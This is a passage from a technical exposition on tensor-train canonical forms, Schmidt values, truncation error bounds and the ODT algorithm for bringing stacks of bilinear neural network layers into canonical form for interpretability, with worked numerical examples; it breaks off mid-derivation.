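Now we change the gauge on the first bond with the matrix X, which has rows (1,1) and (1,2). Its inverse has rows (2,−1) and (−1,1). The first core becomes A_1[1] = (1,1) and A_1[2] = (1,2). In the second core, A_2[1] now has rows (2,0) and (−1,0), and A_2[2] has rows (0,−1) and (0,1). The columns of P_1 were perpendicular but are now (1,1) and (1,2), about 18 degrees apart.

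The first step of the QR sweep decomposes the stacked first core, which is X itself:

- Q has rows (1,−1)/√2 and (1,1)/√2.
- R has rows (√2, 3/√2) and (0, 1/√2).

Q becomes the new first core. Multiplying R into the second core gives A_2[1] with rows (1,0)/√2 and (−1,0)/√2, and A_2[2] with rows (0,1)/√2 and (0,1)/√2. This core already satisfies the left condition, so the second QR step leaves it unchanged, and the train is left-canonical.

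But Q is a rotation by 45 degrees, so each coordinate of the bond mixes e1 and e2 in equal parts. The angle comes from the scrambling, not from T. If the first column of X had been (1,0), QR would have returned e1 and e2 directly.

The Gram matrix of the first bond, with rows (0.625, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.625), provides the missing information. Its eigenvectors are (1,−1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (1,1)/√2, with eigenvalue ¼. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the Schmidt values, 1 and ½. Using the eigenvectors as the columns of V, we get A_1[1]V = (1,0) and A_1[2]V = (0,1), which is the original first core.

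The QR sweep has to come before the diagonalisation. If we had diagonalised the Gram matrix of the scrambled train without the sweep, we would have found eigenvalues of about 5.45 and 0.046, whose square roots are 2.34 and 0.21. These values depend on X as well as on T.

### The Vidal form

The left- and right-canonical forms treat the two sides of a cut differently. Vidal's notation avoids this by giving each bond a diagonal matrix of its own:

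T(i1,...,iN) = Γ_1[i1] Λ_1 Γ_2[i2] Λ_2 ... Λ_(N−1) Γ_N[iN].

The entries of Λ_k are the Schmidt values at cut k, usually in descending order. The cores Γ_k satisfy two orthogonality conditions:

Σ_i (Λ_(k−1) Γ_k[i])ᵀ (Λ_(k−1) Γ_k[i]) = I,

Σ_i (Γ_k[i] Λ_k) (Γ_k[i] Λ_k)ᵀ = I.

To apply them to the end cores as well, we set Λ_0 = Λ_N = 1 and assume that T has length 1.

The first condition means that Λ_(k−1)Γ_k is a core of a left-canonical train, and the second that Γ_kΛ_k is a core of a right-canonical one. We can therefore convert the Vidal form to the left-canonical form by multiplying every Λ into the core on its right, or to the right-canonical form by multiplying every Λ into the core on its left. We can also keep one Λ_k separate, multiplying those before it into the cores on their right and those after it into the cores on their left. The cores to the left of Λ_k then multiply out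 to the left Schmidt vectors, and those to its right multiply out to the right Schmidt vectors, so we can read off the Schmidt decomposition at any cut.

For the T of the worked example, Λ_1 and Λ_2 both have diagonal entries 1 and ½. The outer cores Γ_1 and Γ_3 each pick out a coordinate. Γ_2[1] is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, and Γ_2[2] is the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 2. Multiplying along the chain recovers T(2,2,2) = ½ · 2 · ½ = ½.

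The conversion in the other direction is harder. Schollwöck starts from a right-canonical train and sweeps from the left with SVDs, keeping the singular values from every step. Each SVD yields a left-canonical core A_k, and Γ_k = Λ_(k−1)⁻¹A_k. Γ_2[2] contains a 2 because A_2[2] has a 1 in that position, which is divided by the Schmidt value ½.

*Tutorial 4*, part of an online course on tensor networks, describes a method that needs no sweep. It computes a Gram matrix for each side of a bond, P_kᵀP_k on the left and Q_kQ_kᵀ on the right, and changes the gauge by their square roots. This leaves a small matrix on the bond, and the SVD of that matrix gives the Schmidt values. Since changing the gauge of one bond does not affect the rest of the network, we can treat all bonds independently. The method works for any network without loops, including the trees that stacks of bilinear layers form.

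It also shows why the result does not depend on the starting gauge. A change of gauge X turns the left Gram matrix into XᵀP_kᵀP_kX and the right one into X⁻¹Q_kQ_kᵀ(X⁻¹)ᵀ. In their product, the inner X and X⁻¹ cancel, and the outer Xᵀ and (X⁻¹)ᵀ leave the eigenvalues, which are the squared Schmidt values, unchanged. In the scrambled example, the left Gram matrix has rows (2,3) and (3,5), and the right one has rows (4.25, −2.25) and (−2.25, 1.25). Their product has eigenvalues 1 and ¼, although neither matrix has these eigenvalues on its own.

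### The uniqueness theorem and its exceptions

According to Perez-Garcia and colleagues, the canonical form of a train with open ends is unique up to permutations and degeneracies in the Schmidt decomposition. A degeneracy means two or more Schmidt values are equal.

This is because the left Schmidt vectors at cut k are eigenvectors of M_kM_kᵀ, which depends only on T. If an eigenvalue differs from all the others, its unit eigenvector is fixed up to sign. The Schmidt vectors at all the cuts determine the cores, because the (a, b) entry of A_k[i] is the inner product of the b-th Schmidt vector at cut k with the a-th Schmidt vector at cut k−1 extended by e_i. There are three exceptions.

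**Order.** We may list the Schmidt values in any order. Sorting them from largest to smallest removes this freedom, unless some are equal.

**Signs.** Replacing u_a by −u_a and v_a by −v_a leaves their product the same. For complex tensors, u_a can take any phase factor if v_a takes one that cancels it. A bond with 256 distinct Schmidt values has 2^256 possible sign patterns, all describing the same 256 lines through the origin. We can therefore ask which inputs lie far out along a Schmidt vector and whether two inputs fall on the same side, but which side is positive is a convention.

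If two singular values are equal, s_1 = s_2, we can rotate u_1 and u_2 in their plane by any angle, and v_1 and v_2 by the same angle, without changing the sum s_1u_1v_1ᵀ + s_2u_2v_2ᵀ. For m equal values, we can apply any orthogonal m×m matrix to the u vectors and the same matrix to the v vectors, which gives m(m−1)/2 free parameters. Only the spaces that these vectors span are fixed.

The last exception can undo everything the second step achieved. If the coefficient ½ in the worked example were 1, the Gram matrix of the first bond would be the identity after the QR step, and every orthonormal basis would consist of its eigenvectors. The cores rotated by 45 degrees would then already count as canonical, although T would still be the sum of two simple terms. Exactly equal Schmidt values also occur in functions that people care about, such as the one that tests whether a string of bits contains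 an even number of ones.

With minimal bonds, the freedom on a bond of dimension r is as follows:

| Form | Allowed change of basis | Continuous parameters | For r = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | any invertible matrix | r² | 65,536 |
| Left-canonical, right-canonical or mixed | any orthogonal matrix | r(r−1)/2 | 32,640 |
| Vidal, all Schmidt values different | signs | 0 | 0 |
| Vidal, one group of m equal values | signs, and an orthogonal matrix within the group | m(m−1)/2 | 45 if m = 10 |

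The theorem gives uniqueness relative to these conditions. Other conditions, such as those that define the minimal canonical form, can select different cores for the same tensor.

### Truncation

The Schmidt values also measure how much each bond direction contributes to T. As with any matrix, the best way to reduce a single bond to r′ dimensions is to keep the r′ largest values. The error is then the square root of the sum of the squares of the discarded values, by the theorem in *Tutorial 4*.

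This is only true in the right gauge. Suppose we want to reduce the first bond of the worked example to one dimension by deleting one of its two coordinates:

- In the scrambled gauge, deleting the second coordinate gives an error of 2.5, and deleting the first gives 2.9. Both are larger than the norm of T, which is 1.12, so it would be better to replace T by zero.
- After the QR sweep, deleting either coordinate gives an error of 0.79.
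- In the Schmidt basis, deleting the second coordinate gives an error of 0.5, the smallest possible.

To compress a whole chain, we first run a QR sweep from left to right, then sweep back with SVDs, dropping the smallest singular values at each bond before moving to the next. At every step, the cores on both sides of the current bond are isometries, so the singular values are the Schmidt values of the current train. *Tensor-Train Decomposition* (Oseledets, 2011) introduced a fast procedure of this kind, called rounding.

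The errors from different bonds combine in a simple way. *A Randomized Block Krylov Method for Tensor Train Approximation* (2023) gives the bound for the repeated SVDs of a full tensor:

‖T − T′‖² ≤ ε_1² + ε_2² + ... + ε_(N−1)²,

where ε_k² is the sum of the discarded squared Schmidt values at cut k of the original tensor. The first SVD splits T into a part it keeps and a part it discards, and these are perpendicular. All later steps work inside the part that was kept, so the errors they make are perpendicular to the first one, and by Pythagoras the squares add up. At each later step, the earlier truncations have already removed something from the tensor, so the amount discarded there is at most ε_k².

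The bound can overestimate the error. If we reduce both bonds of the worked example to dimension 1, each cut contributes ¼, so the bound on the squared error is ½. But the first truncation removes the term ½ e2⊗e2⊗e2 and the second removes nothing more, so the actual squared error is ¼.

The bound also leads to a comparison with the best possible result. Let T* be the best approximation of T with the same bond dimensions. (It exists because, as *A New Tensor Network* (2026) notes, the set of tensors with bounded ranks is closed.) At each cut, the unfolding of T* has rank at most r_k, and no matrix of that rank is closer to M_k than ε_k. So every ε_k is at most ‖T − T*‖. Adding up N−1 such terms gives

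‖T − T′‖ ≤ √(N−1) ‖T − T*‖.

For a chain of fifty cores, the factor is 7. *Singular value decompositions over ∗-algebras with applications to tensor decompositions* (2026) shows that the same factor holds even for tensors of quaternions, whose products depend on the order of multiplication.

The first bound lets us set a tolerance in advance. To keep the total error below 1% of the norm of T, it is enough to keep the error of each SVD below 1%/√(N−1) of that norm, or about 0.14% for fifty cores. The tensor and the tolerance then determine the bond dimensions, so we don't need to choose them beforehand.

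How close the result comes to the optimum in practice depends on how much we discard. *Tutorial 4* says that the order of truncations usually has a negligible effect. Schollwöck notes that in a sweep from right to left, each truncation depends on those already made further right but not vice versa, and warns that the result may be far from optimal after large truncations. He recommends using it as the starting point for a second procedure that improves one core at a time. In a general gauge, each improvement requires solving a large system of linear equations. In the mixed form centred on the current core, the matrix of that system is the identity, so we can write down the solution directly.

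Sun, Shirakawa and Yunoki (2024), in *Improved real-space parallelizable matrix-product state compression*, truncate all bonds at once to spread the work over many processors. They start from the Vidal form and keep only the largest entries of each Λ. The guarantee is weaker by a factor of 2, so the squared error is at most twice the sum of all the discarded squared values. Schollwöck quotes the same factor.

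Truncating all bonds at once also generally destroys the canonical form, because removing directions from one bond changes the vectors that must be orthogonal at the others. The entries of Λ are then no longer exactly the Schmidt values of the tensor that the train represents, which matters when interpreting a compressed train. Sun and colleagues restore the form with repeated SVDs of neighbouring pairs of cores, and prove that N/2 rounds are always enough for a chain of N cores when N is even. In tests on random chains of 20 and 24 cores with all bonds cut to half their size, most of the deviation from canonical form disappeared in the first few rounds.

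### Nearly equal and very small Schmidt values

The uniqueness theorem treats equal and different Schmidt values as separate cases, but in numerical work there is no sharp boundary between them. If two values are close, a small change in the tensor can rotate their Schmidt vectors by a large angle.

To see this, take T = e1⊗e1⊗e1 + s e2⊗e2⊗e2 with s slightly below 1, and add the small tensor ε(e1⊗e2⊗e2 + e2⊗e1⊗e1). At the first cut, the nonzero columns of the unfolding form the symmetric matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, s). Its singular vectors are e1 and e2 turned by an angle θ, where

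tan 2θ = 2ε/(1 − s).

The angle depends on the size of the change divided by the gap between the two values. For ε = 0.001, which changes T by roughly a tenth of a per cent, the results are:

| s | Gap | Rotation of the Schmidt vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1° |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.7° |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 31.7° |
| 1 | 0 | 45° |

For s = 0.999, the Schmidt values change only slightly, from 1 and 0.999 to about 1.0006 and 0.9984. In general, no singular value can change by more than the norm of the perturbation. Stable Schmidt values are therefore no evidence that the vectors are stable.

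Closely spaced Schmidt values are hard to avoid on a large bond. If 256 of them lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours is at most 0.004. Changing the tensor by that amount, through rounding the weights or a little more training, may be enough to thoroughly mix many neighbouring Schmidt vectors. The canonical form would still be unique for each tensor, before and after the change, but a description of the individual directions in one might not apply to the other.

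When several singular values lie close together, it is safer to interpret the space spanned by their Schmidt vectors than the separate vectors, as long as a wide gap separates these values from the rest. *Optimal High-order Tensor SVD via Tensor-Train Orthogonal Iteration* (2020) studies how well the Schmidt spaces of a train can be recovered from noisy data. Its bound on the error in an entire Schmidt space is proportional to the noise level divided by the smallest nonzero singular value at that cut, and does not depend on the gaps between the larger values.

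Very small Schmidt values cause a different problem, particularly for the Vidal form. Computing Γ_k = Λ_(k−1)⁻¹A_k means dividing by every Schmidt value on the bond. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so an entry of A_k that should be zero may come out as 10⁻¹⁶, and dividing it by a Schmidt value of 10⁻¹² turns it into 10⁻⁴. Multiplying by the same Λ_(k−1) later shrinks the error again. But to obtain a right-canonical core we multiply Γ_k by Λ_k from the other side, where the matching entry may be close to 1, so the error stays. The core is then no longer an isometry, although every later step of the algorithm relies on it being one.

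Schollwöck advises setting Schmidt values below about 10⁻⁸ to zero and removing their directions from the bond. Each contributes at most 10⁻¹⁶ to the squared norm, so removing them has almost no effect on accuracy. Values this small are also hard to compute from a Gram matrix, because its eigenvalues are the squares of the Schmidt values, and the smallest are lost in the rounding errors of the larger entries.

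Computing the left-canonical, right-canonical and mixed forms requires no division, since QR and SVD sweeps only multiply by orthogonal matrices and pass the remaining factor on. Tyrtyshnikov, who co-wrote the 2009 paper that introduced the tensor train, later helped prove that a train can be computed in a backward stable way with Householder matrices, which are reflections. Backward stable means that the computed train is the exact answer for a tensor very close to the given one. Individual Schmidt vectors can still be inaccurate when their Schmidt values are nearly equal, because the exact vectors of two very close tensors can then be far apart.

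## How is a stack of bilinear layers brought into canonical form?

The sweeps for a tensor train work because cutting any bond separates the chain into two parts. Every tensor network without loops has this property, and *Canonicalization of Loop-free Tensor Networks* (Tellenbach, 2022) uses the same kind of steps to bring all such networks into canonical form. A stack of bilinear layers becomes a tree when we draw each copy of a layer's input vector separately. Otherwise the stack appears to have loops, because each layer uses its input vector twice.

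### From a stack to a tree

Take two layers with tensors B1 and B2, and leave out the embedding and unembedding. The first layer computes z(a) = Σ B1(a,i,j) x(i) x(j), and the second computes y(k) = Σ B2(k,a,b) z(a) z(b). Substituting one into the other gives

y(k) = Σ B2(k,a,b) B1(a,i,j) B1(b,m,n) x(i) x(j) x(m) x(n).

Because z occurs twice, B1 occurs twice and x four times. Everything except the four copies of x is a fixed tensor T(k,i,j,m,n), a tree with B2 at the root and a copy of B1 on each of its two branches. A stack of L layers has 2^L copies of the input, 2^(L−1) copies of its first layer, and so on down to one copy of its last layer.

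Dooms and colleagues treat the copying as a separate operation, which they call cloning. Cloning is the only nonlinear step, since doubling x multiplies x⊗x by four. If we fed four different vectors into the tree above, the output would be linear in each of them. So we can run the network as a stack, computing each layer once, and analyse it as a tree.

Every term in the formula for y is a product of exactly four input entries. In terms of lower degree, the constant 1 that Dooms and colleagues append to the input fills the empty places. With the input (1,x), where x is a single number, one layer can compute

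(a + bx)(c + dx) = ac + (ad + bc)x + bdx².

In a two-layer stack, the term 5x becomes 5·x·1·1·1, which has the required four factors besides the coefficient 5. The second layer therefore needs a constant too, and the first layer can supply one by multiplying 1 by 1. CompInterp's *Introduction*, which opens an online tutorial by the group around Dooms, gives a general condition for turning a network into tensors, which is that the first coordinate of every internal vector must hold a constant.

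### The singular value decomposition of a tree

*Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018) treats the tensor train and the balanced tree as two cases of one format. A function that needs bonds of size R in a chain needs bonds of size at most about R² in a balanced tree. A function that needs bonds of size R in a balanced tree can need bonds of size about R^(log₂ d) in a chain, where d is the number of inputs, so eight inputs give R³. Finding the best tree is intractable in practice, but a bilinear stack requires no search because its layers fix the shape of the tree and all the leaves receive the same vector.

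Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov (2009) and Lars Grasedyck extended the SVD to such trees. At every bond, their hierarchical SVD unfolds the tensor into a matrix, with the inputs below the bond as rows and everything else as columns, and takes the SVD of that matrix. The singular vectors are too long to store, but each is a linear combination of products of the singular vectors at the bonds just below, so it is enough to store the coefficients in a small core.

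For a matrix, the hierarchical SVD reduces to the ordinary SVD. Grasedyck (2009), in *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors*, proves that truncating the hierarchical SVD gives an almost best approximation, and reports an attainable accuracy only two to three digits short of machine precision.

A general tree has a different core at every node. With eight inputs, it has seven three-index cores and eight leaf matrices. A three-layer bilinear stack has the same tree but only three different layer cores and one embedding. Dooms and colleagues designed ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation) to exploit this repetition. It does each calculation once per layer and applies the result to all copies of that layer.

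This requires the two inputs of a layer to be interchangeable, so ODT first averages each layer's tensor over the two input orders. Otherwise, a layer that computes x1·x2 might take only x1 from the left copy of its input and only x2 from the right copy. The two copies of the bond would then need different bases, although they carry the same vector.

### Orthogonalisation from input to output

The first sweep uses the RQ decomposition, a variant of QR that writes a wide matrix as a square matrix with zeros below the diagonal, times a matrix Q with orthonormal rows. The square factors are R_0, R_1 and so on here, and have nothing to do with the weight matrix R of a bilinear layer. For a network with embedding E, layer tensors B_1 to B_L and unembedding U, the sweep runs as follows:

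1. Decompose the embedding as E = R_0 Q_0 and keep Q_0 as the new embedding.
2. Multiply R_0 into both inputs of the first layer, so that B_1 becomes B_1(R_0⊗R_0).
3. Flatten this core into a matrix with h rows and h² columns, where h is the size of the bonds. Decompose it as R_1 Q_1, keep Q_1 as the new core, and multiply R_1 into both inputs of the second layer.
4. Continue to the last layer. The unembedding has only one input, so it becomes U R_L.

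The matrix R_0⊗R_0 applies R_0 to each of the two copies. In a tensor train, only one matrix moves across a bond at each step, but here two do, so any scale factor is squared at each layer. If E is ten times an isometry, the first layer absorbs a factor of 100, the second 10⁴ and the third 10⁸, and the accumulated factor ends up in the unembedding. In a deep stack, it is safer to store these scale factors separately.

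To check that the result is canonical, let W_l be the matrix we get by multiplying out everything below one copy of bond l, with one row for each coordinate of the bond. Bond 1 lies directly above the embedding, so W_1 = Q_0. Each layer combines two copies of the subtree below it, which gives W_(l+1) = Q_l (W_l⊗W_l) and therefore

W_(l+1) W_(l+1)ᵀ = Q_l (W_l W_lᵀ ⊗ W_l W_lᵀ) Q_lᵀ.

By the same induction as for a tensor train, all the subtrees are therefore isometries, up to the unembedding.

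In a tensor train, any core can be the centre, and Tellenbach shows that the same is true of every network without loops. In a bilinear stack, however, the centre has to stay at the output end, because placing it on one copy of a lower layer would make that copy different from the others.

### Diagonalisation from output to input

The second sweep computes the Gram matrix of every bond. Starting from G_(L+1) = UᵀU, where U now includes the factor R_L, it works downwards:

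G_l(a,b) = Σ Q_l(c,a,e) G_(l+1)(c,d) Q_l(d,b,e), summed over c, d and e.

The indices a and b belong to the copy of the bond we are examining, and e belongs to the other copy. For the other copy, we only need to sum over e, because the subtree below it is an isometry and gives the identity when contracted with its transpose.

In a three-layer stack, the lowest bond has eight copies. If we cut one and contract the rest of the tree with its transpose, only the three layer cores along the path from the cut to the root are left. The other seven leaves hang from this path in groups of one, two and four, and each group cancels in the same way. The calculation therefore takes one step per layer, even though the tree doubles in size with every layer. As CompInterp's *Diagonalisation* points out, the copies are all equal, so it is enough to do this for one of them.

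The eigenvalues of G_l are the squared Schmidt values of T at one copy of the bond. Their sum is ‖T‖² at every bond, which gives a simple check on an implementation. ODT diagonalizes G_l as V_l Λ_l V_lᵀ, with the eigenvalues in descending order, and uses the columns of V_l as the new basis of the bond. As in a tensor train, this basis is unique up to signs if the eigenvalues are all different. Copies of a bond share a basis, so they also share its signs.

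We can also order the directions by their effect on something other than the whole output. In an image classifier, for example, we could replace U with the row that computes the score for the digit 9. The same downward sweep would then rank every bond direction by its contribution to that score.

### Truncation

To shorten a bond, ODT keeps only the first r_l columns of V_l. The layer core becomes

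V_(l+1)ᵀ Q_l (V_l⊗V_l),

the embedding becomes V_1ᵀQ_0, and the unembedding becomes U V_(L+1). Since one core stands for all the copies of a layer, this truncates every copy of the bond at once. If we keep all the columns, the function does not change.

Truncating all bonds at once generally destroys the canonical form, as it does in a tensor train, although Dooms and colleagues write that the truncated network keeps its isometric cores. For example, if a layer has the single output 0.8x1² + 0.6x2², its flattened core is a row of norm 1 and therefore an isometry. Dropping x2 leaves 0.8x1², whose row has norm 0.8 and is not an isometry. Running the first two steps again on the truncated network restores the canonical form.

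### How large the error can be

Let σ_1, σ_2 and so on be the Schmidt values at one copy of a bond. Grelier and colleagues prove a bound for general trees, which takes the following form for a stack of L layers. If at every bond

sum of discarded σ² ≤ ε² / (2^(L+1) − 1) × sum of all σ²,

then ‖T − T′‖ ≤ ε‖T‖, where T′ is the truncated tensor. The denominator is the number of places where the tree has been cut down to size: 2^L copies of the lowest bond, half as many of the next, and so on up to one copy of the highest. For three layers it is 15.

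Dooms and colleagues state this condition in terms of ‖G_l‖², the squared Frobenius norm of the Gram matrix. The eigenvalues of G_l are the squared singular values σ², so ‖G_l‖² is the sum of σ⁴, which makes small singular values look much less important than they are. The paper calls the eigenvalues themselves singular values, which would incorrectly make ‖G_l‖² the sum of σ².

For example, consider a single layer that computes

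y = x1² + 0.1(x2² + x3² + ... + x101²).

At the lower bond, one Schmidt value is 1 and a hundred are 0.1. If we discard the hundred small ones, we remove 0.01 out of 1.01 from the sum of fourth powers. With three cuts in the tree, the condition as printed would guarantee an error of at most 17% of the norm. But we also remove 1 out of 2 from the sum of squares, so the actual error is 71%.

The correct bound holds because, as in a tensor train, each cut adds at most the sum of its discarded σ² to the squared error. This also shows how the bonds compare. Write δ_l² for the sum of the discarded σ² at one copy of bond l. For three layers,

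‖T − T′‖² ≤ 8δ_1² + 4δ_2² + 2δ_3² + δ_4².

The same discarded amount counts eight times as much at the lowest bond as at the highest, because the lowest bond occurs eight times in the tree. Truncating the upper bonds more aggressively, instead of applying the same threshold everywhere, would therefore allow more compression for the same total error.

The error of ODT is at most √(2^(L+1) − 1) times that of the best possible tree with the same bond sizes. This factor is about 3.9 for three layers and 45 for ten. The bound may be pessimistic, but *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a collection of open questions from a workshop, lists improving it as an open problem. Its contributors know of no polynomial-time algorithm with a generally better guarantee for any kind of tree. For the Tucker decomposition, which is a tree with only one level, the bound is known to be tight for some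 tensor sizes.

A small error in T does not guarantee a small error in the output. T is applied to 2^L copies of the input, so the output can change by up to ‖T − T′‖ times the 2^L-th power of the input's length. With three layers and an input of length 2, counting the appended constant, the error in T can be multiplied by as much as 256. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to future work.

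### What it costs

The slowest operations are decomposing an h×h² matrix, multiplying a square matrix into a core, and computing a Gram matrix from the one above it. Each takes on the order of h⁴ steps, so the total time is O(L·h⁴). A full core has h³ entries, and Dooms and colleagues expect memory to become a problem before running time does.

At their width of 256, h⁴ is about 4.3 billion, and a modern processor can do that many operations in seconds. Each core takes 67 megabytes in single precision. At a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, a core would take 275 gigabytes.

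It is possible to avoid storing the full cores. For a layer with weight matrices L, R and D, the symmetrised core B satisfies

BBᵀ = ½ D [(LLᵀ)⊙(RRᵀ) + (LRᵀ)⊙(RLᵀ)] Dᵀ.

If there are about as many hidden entries as bond coordinates, the right side takes on the order of h³ steps and h² memory. We need only BBᵀ to find a square factor R_l, and the downward sweep has a similar formula. Tellenbach also orthogonalises networks with small matrices of this kind. He computes them by contracting a branch with its own conjugate, and prefers them to a QR decomposition of every tensor.

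The shortcut loses precision, as methods that use Gram matrices usually do. In single precision, singular values below a few ten-thousandths of the largest are lost to rounding error. The second sweep of ODT already has this problem, and with the shortcut the first sweep has it too.

### Local and global ordering

A simpler way to find the important directions would be to take the SVD of each layer separately. The following two-layer network shows why this can fail:

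h1 = 10x1², h2 = x2², y = h2².

The flattened core of the first layer has two rows, one with a 10 in position (1,1) and one with a 1 in position (2,2). Its singular values are 10 and 1, so the SVD ranks h1 first. If we kept only the top direction on this bond, we would lose h2 and the output would be zero for every input. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary over a dataset, would also rank h1 first if x1 and x2 had the same distribution.

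ODT gives the opposite ranking:

- In the first sweep, the RQ decomposition of the first layer gives R_1 with diagonal entries 10 and 1. Multiplying R_1⊗R_1 into the second layer changes nothing, because that layer uses only h2.
- In the second sweep, the Gram matrix of the bond between the layers is diagonal with entries 0 and 1. The direction of h1 has Schmidt value 0, and we can remove it without any error.
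- One step further down, the Gram matrix of the input bond also has diagonal entries 0 and 1, so x1 is unnecessary too. Both bonds shrink to one dimension, and the network computes y = x2⁴ exactly as before.

The factor of 10 matters as soon as the output depends on h1. Suppose that y = h2² + c·h1². The second layer has entries c and 1, and R_1⊗R_1 multiplies c by 100, because h1 enters twice and each copy brings a factor of 10. The Schmidt values are therefore 100c and 1, so h1 comes first whenever c is larger than 0.01. This ranking depends on both layers, since the second layer's entries alone would put h1 first only when c is larger than 1.

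CompInterp calls the two rankings local and global importance, and reports that the global one works much better in practice. Dooms and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a trained classifier, where the layers had no low-rank structure individually but the network as a whole did. Importance here means only the contribution to the norm of T, which counts all input entries equally, whether or not they vary in real data.

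### What the new basis gives up

In the layers of Dooms and colleagues, which have no matrix D, the hidden entries are also the coordinates of the next bond. Before ODT, each coordinate is therefore a product of two linear functions of the layer's input. After ODT, each coordinate is generally a weighted sum of all 256 such products, so it no longer corresponds to a single hidden unit that could be used to explain the network one unit at a time.

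The layer also needs more storage in the new form. The two weight matrices have 131,072 entries, while the full core has 16.8 million. The algorithm does not force any of the core's entries to be zero, though many may be close to zero in a trained network. Truncation helps, but the full core only becomes smaller than the original two matrices once the bonds on both sides have shrunk to about 50 dimensions, so removing half the bond dimensions does not halve the size of the model.

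A compromise is to keep the entrywise product and add the matrix D, which the original layer lacked. With 256 hidden entries and bonds of size 50, L, R and D have 38,400 entries in total. The products inside the layer stay in their old basis, while the bonds above and below are in the new one. An explanation can refer to both, but it must also describe how each bond direction combines the products.

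The coordinate that holds the constant is not protected from mixing either. If a Gram matrix mixes it with other coordinates, a direction on that bond no longer separates the fixed part of the computation from the part that depends on the input, and we would have to undo the mixing to tell linear terms from quadratic ones.

### Residual connections, normalisation and attention

ODT can handle a residual connection if we include it in the layer's tensor. If coordinate 0 holds the constant, we can add z(k) to the k-th output by adding ½ to the entries B(k,0,k) and B(k,k,0), which keeps the tensor symmetric. The tree keeps its shape, and all three steps still work. CompInterp instead suggests keeping the layer and the connection separate, as a sum of two networks with matching outer indices. This is easier to read, but plain addition requires one shared basis for the whole residual stream, and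 ODT generally finds a different basis for every bond.

Normalisation is harder to avoid in deep stacks. According to CompInterp, dividing by an average over many inputs, as Dooms and colleagues did, fails when the vectors' lengths vary too widely. Dividing each vector by its own length works better in training, but the network is then no longer polynomial.

In a stack of bilinear layers, if the vector that we divide includes the constant, the division only multiplies everything the later layers compute by a positive number. The tree then gives the correct output up to scale, so the highest score in a classifier stays the highest. This fails if the network appends a new constant after each division. In the discussion of *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, a post about transformers built from products, the author writes that RMSNorm can be treated as a tensor network,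 but that normalising the queries and keys of attention cannot.

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. It compares a query from one position with keys from others, and uses the results to weight a sum of values. Standard attention applies a softmax, which is not a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace the softmax with the entrywise product of two linear attention patterns. Each output then depends on five copies of the input: two for queries, two for keys and one for values. The result is again a tree, but each layer branches five ways instead of two. Two such layers therefore have 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 bonds, compared with 7 for two bilinear layers.

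The five copies also have different roles, so their Gram matrices generally differ, but ODT requires a single basis for all of them. One could diagonalise the sum of the five matrices, which minimises the total that enters the error bound, but the result would no longer contain the singular values of the individual cuts.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use part of ODT on attention. They adapt its recursion for Gram matrices to compute inner products between whole networks, and apply this to a language model with two attention layers. The inner products measure how similar two models are, but computing them does not change the basis of any bond or truncate it. CompInterp (2025) announced work on scaling its methods to transformers and convolutional networks, but as of mid-2026 CompInterp's *publications* listed no paper that applies the full algorithm to attention.

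A more basic obstacle is that almost all existing language models use gated layers with an activation function, as Tarasov and colleagues point out, so anyone who wants bilinear layers has to train a model from scratch. We can still stack the three weight matrices of an ordinary gated layer into one array with three indices. But the index that identifies which matrix an entry comes from is not used when the network runs, so decomposing this array does not decompose the function that the layer computes.

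## Do the singular values belong to the function or to the way it is written?

The Schmidt values at a bond depend only on the large tensor T, so changing the gauge does not change them. This is enough in quantum physics, where T is the state that physicists want to describe. Users of a bilinear network care instead about the function it computes. Because every copy of the input is the same vector, many different tensors give the same function, and their Schmidt values can differ. The Schmidt values also depend on how we measure the size of T, and the usual measure ignores which inputs the network will receive.

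### Symmetric tensors and polynomials

Let T have one output and n input indices, each contracted with the same vector x. Reordering the input indices changes T but not the function, because the factors x(i) and x(j) commute. Symmetrisation averages T over all n! orders:

T_sym(i1,...,in) = (1/n!) Σ_σ T(i_σ(1),...,i_σ(n)).

For a single bilinear layer, n = 2, and this is the average over two input orders from earlier. *Symmetric tensors and symmetric tensor rank* (Comon, Golub and colleagues, 2008) shows that symmetrisation is a projection, so applying it a second time changes nothing. The projection is orthogonal, meaning that the part it removes is perpendicular to the part it keeps. T_sym therefore has the smallest norm of all tensors that compute the same polynomial.

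Two different symmetric tensors never compute the same polynomial. To see why, we can recover the tensor from values of the function, a classical procedure called polarisation. For n = 2, the formula is

T_sym(u,v) = ½[f(u+v) − f(u) − f(v)],

where T_sym(u,v) is the number we get by contracting one index with u and the other with v. If f = x1x2, then u = (1,0) and v = (0,1) give ½, which is the entry of the symmetric tensor in position (1,2). For degree n, the formula uses the values of f at sums of up to n vectors. *Symmetric Persistent Tensors and their Hessian* (2025) describes the opposite step, feeding the same vector into every index, as the exact inverse of polarisation.

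So T_sym depends only on the function, and anyone who can run the network on inputs of their choice can compute it without seeing the weights. The correspondence is between symmetric tensors and homogeneous polynomials, whose terms all have the same degree. It also covers polynomials with terms of different degrees, because the constant 1 appended to the input makes every polynomial homogeneous in (1,x).

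### Symmetrising each layer is not enough

ODT symmetrises each layer's tensor separately. In a two-layer stack, this averages over swaps of the two inputs within each copy of the first layer, and over swaps of the two copies. Combining these swaps gives 8 of the 24 possible orderings of the four inputs, and all 8 keep inputs that enter the same copy together. With three layers, and so eight inputs, the proportion falls to 128 of 40,320.

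We can count what remains undetermined. For an input with two entries and bonds as large as necessary, the numbers are:

| Layers | Entries of T | Free entries after symmetrising each layer | Coefficients of the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 256 | 21 | 9 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 231 | 17 |

A single layer has no surplus, but two layers already have one free number that does not affect the function, and it can change the Schmidt vectors completely. Let the first layer compute

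h = (x1², x2², √2·x1x2),

and let the second compute y = hᵀM_c h, where M_c has the rows (1, c/2, 0), (c/2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −c/2). Multiplying out gives

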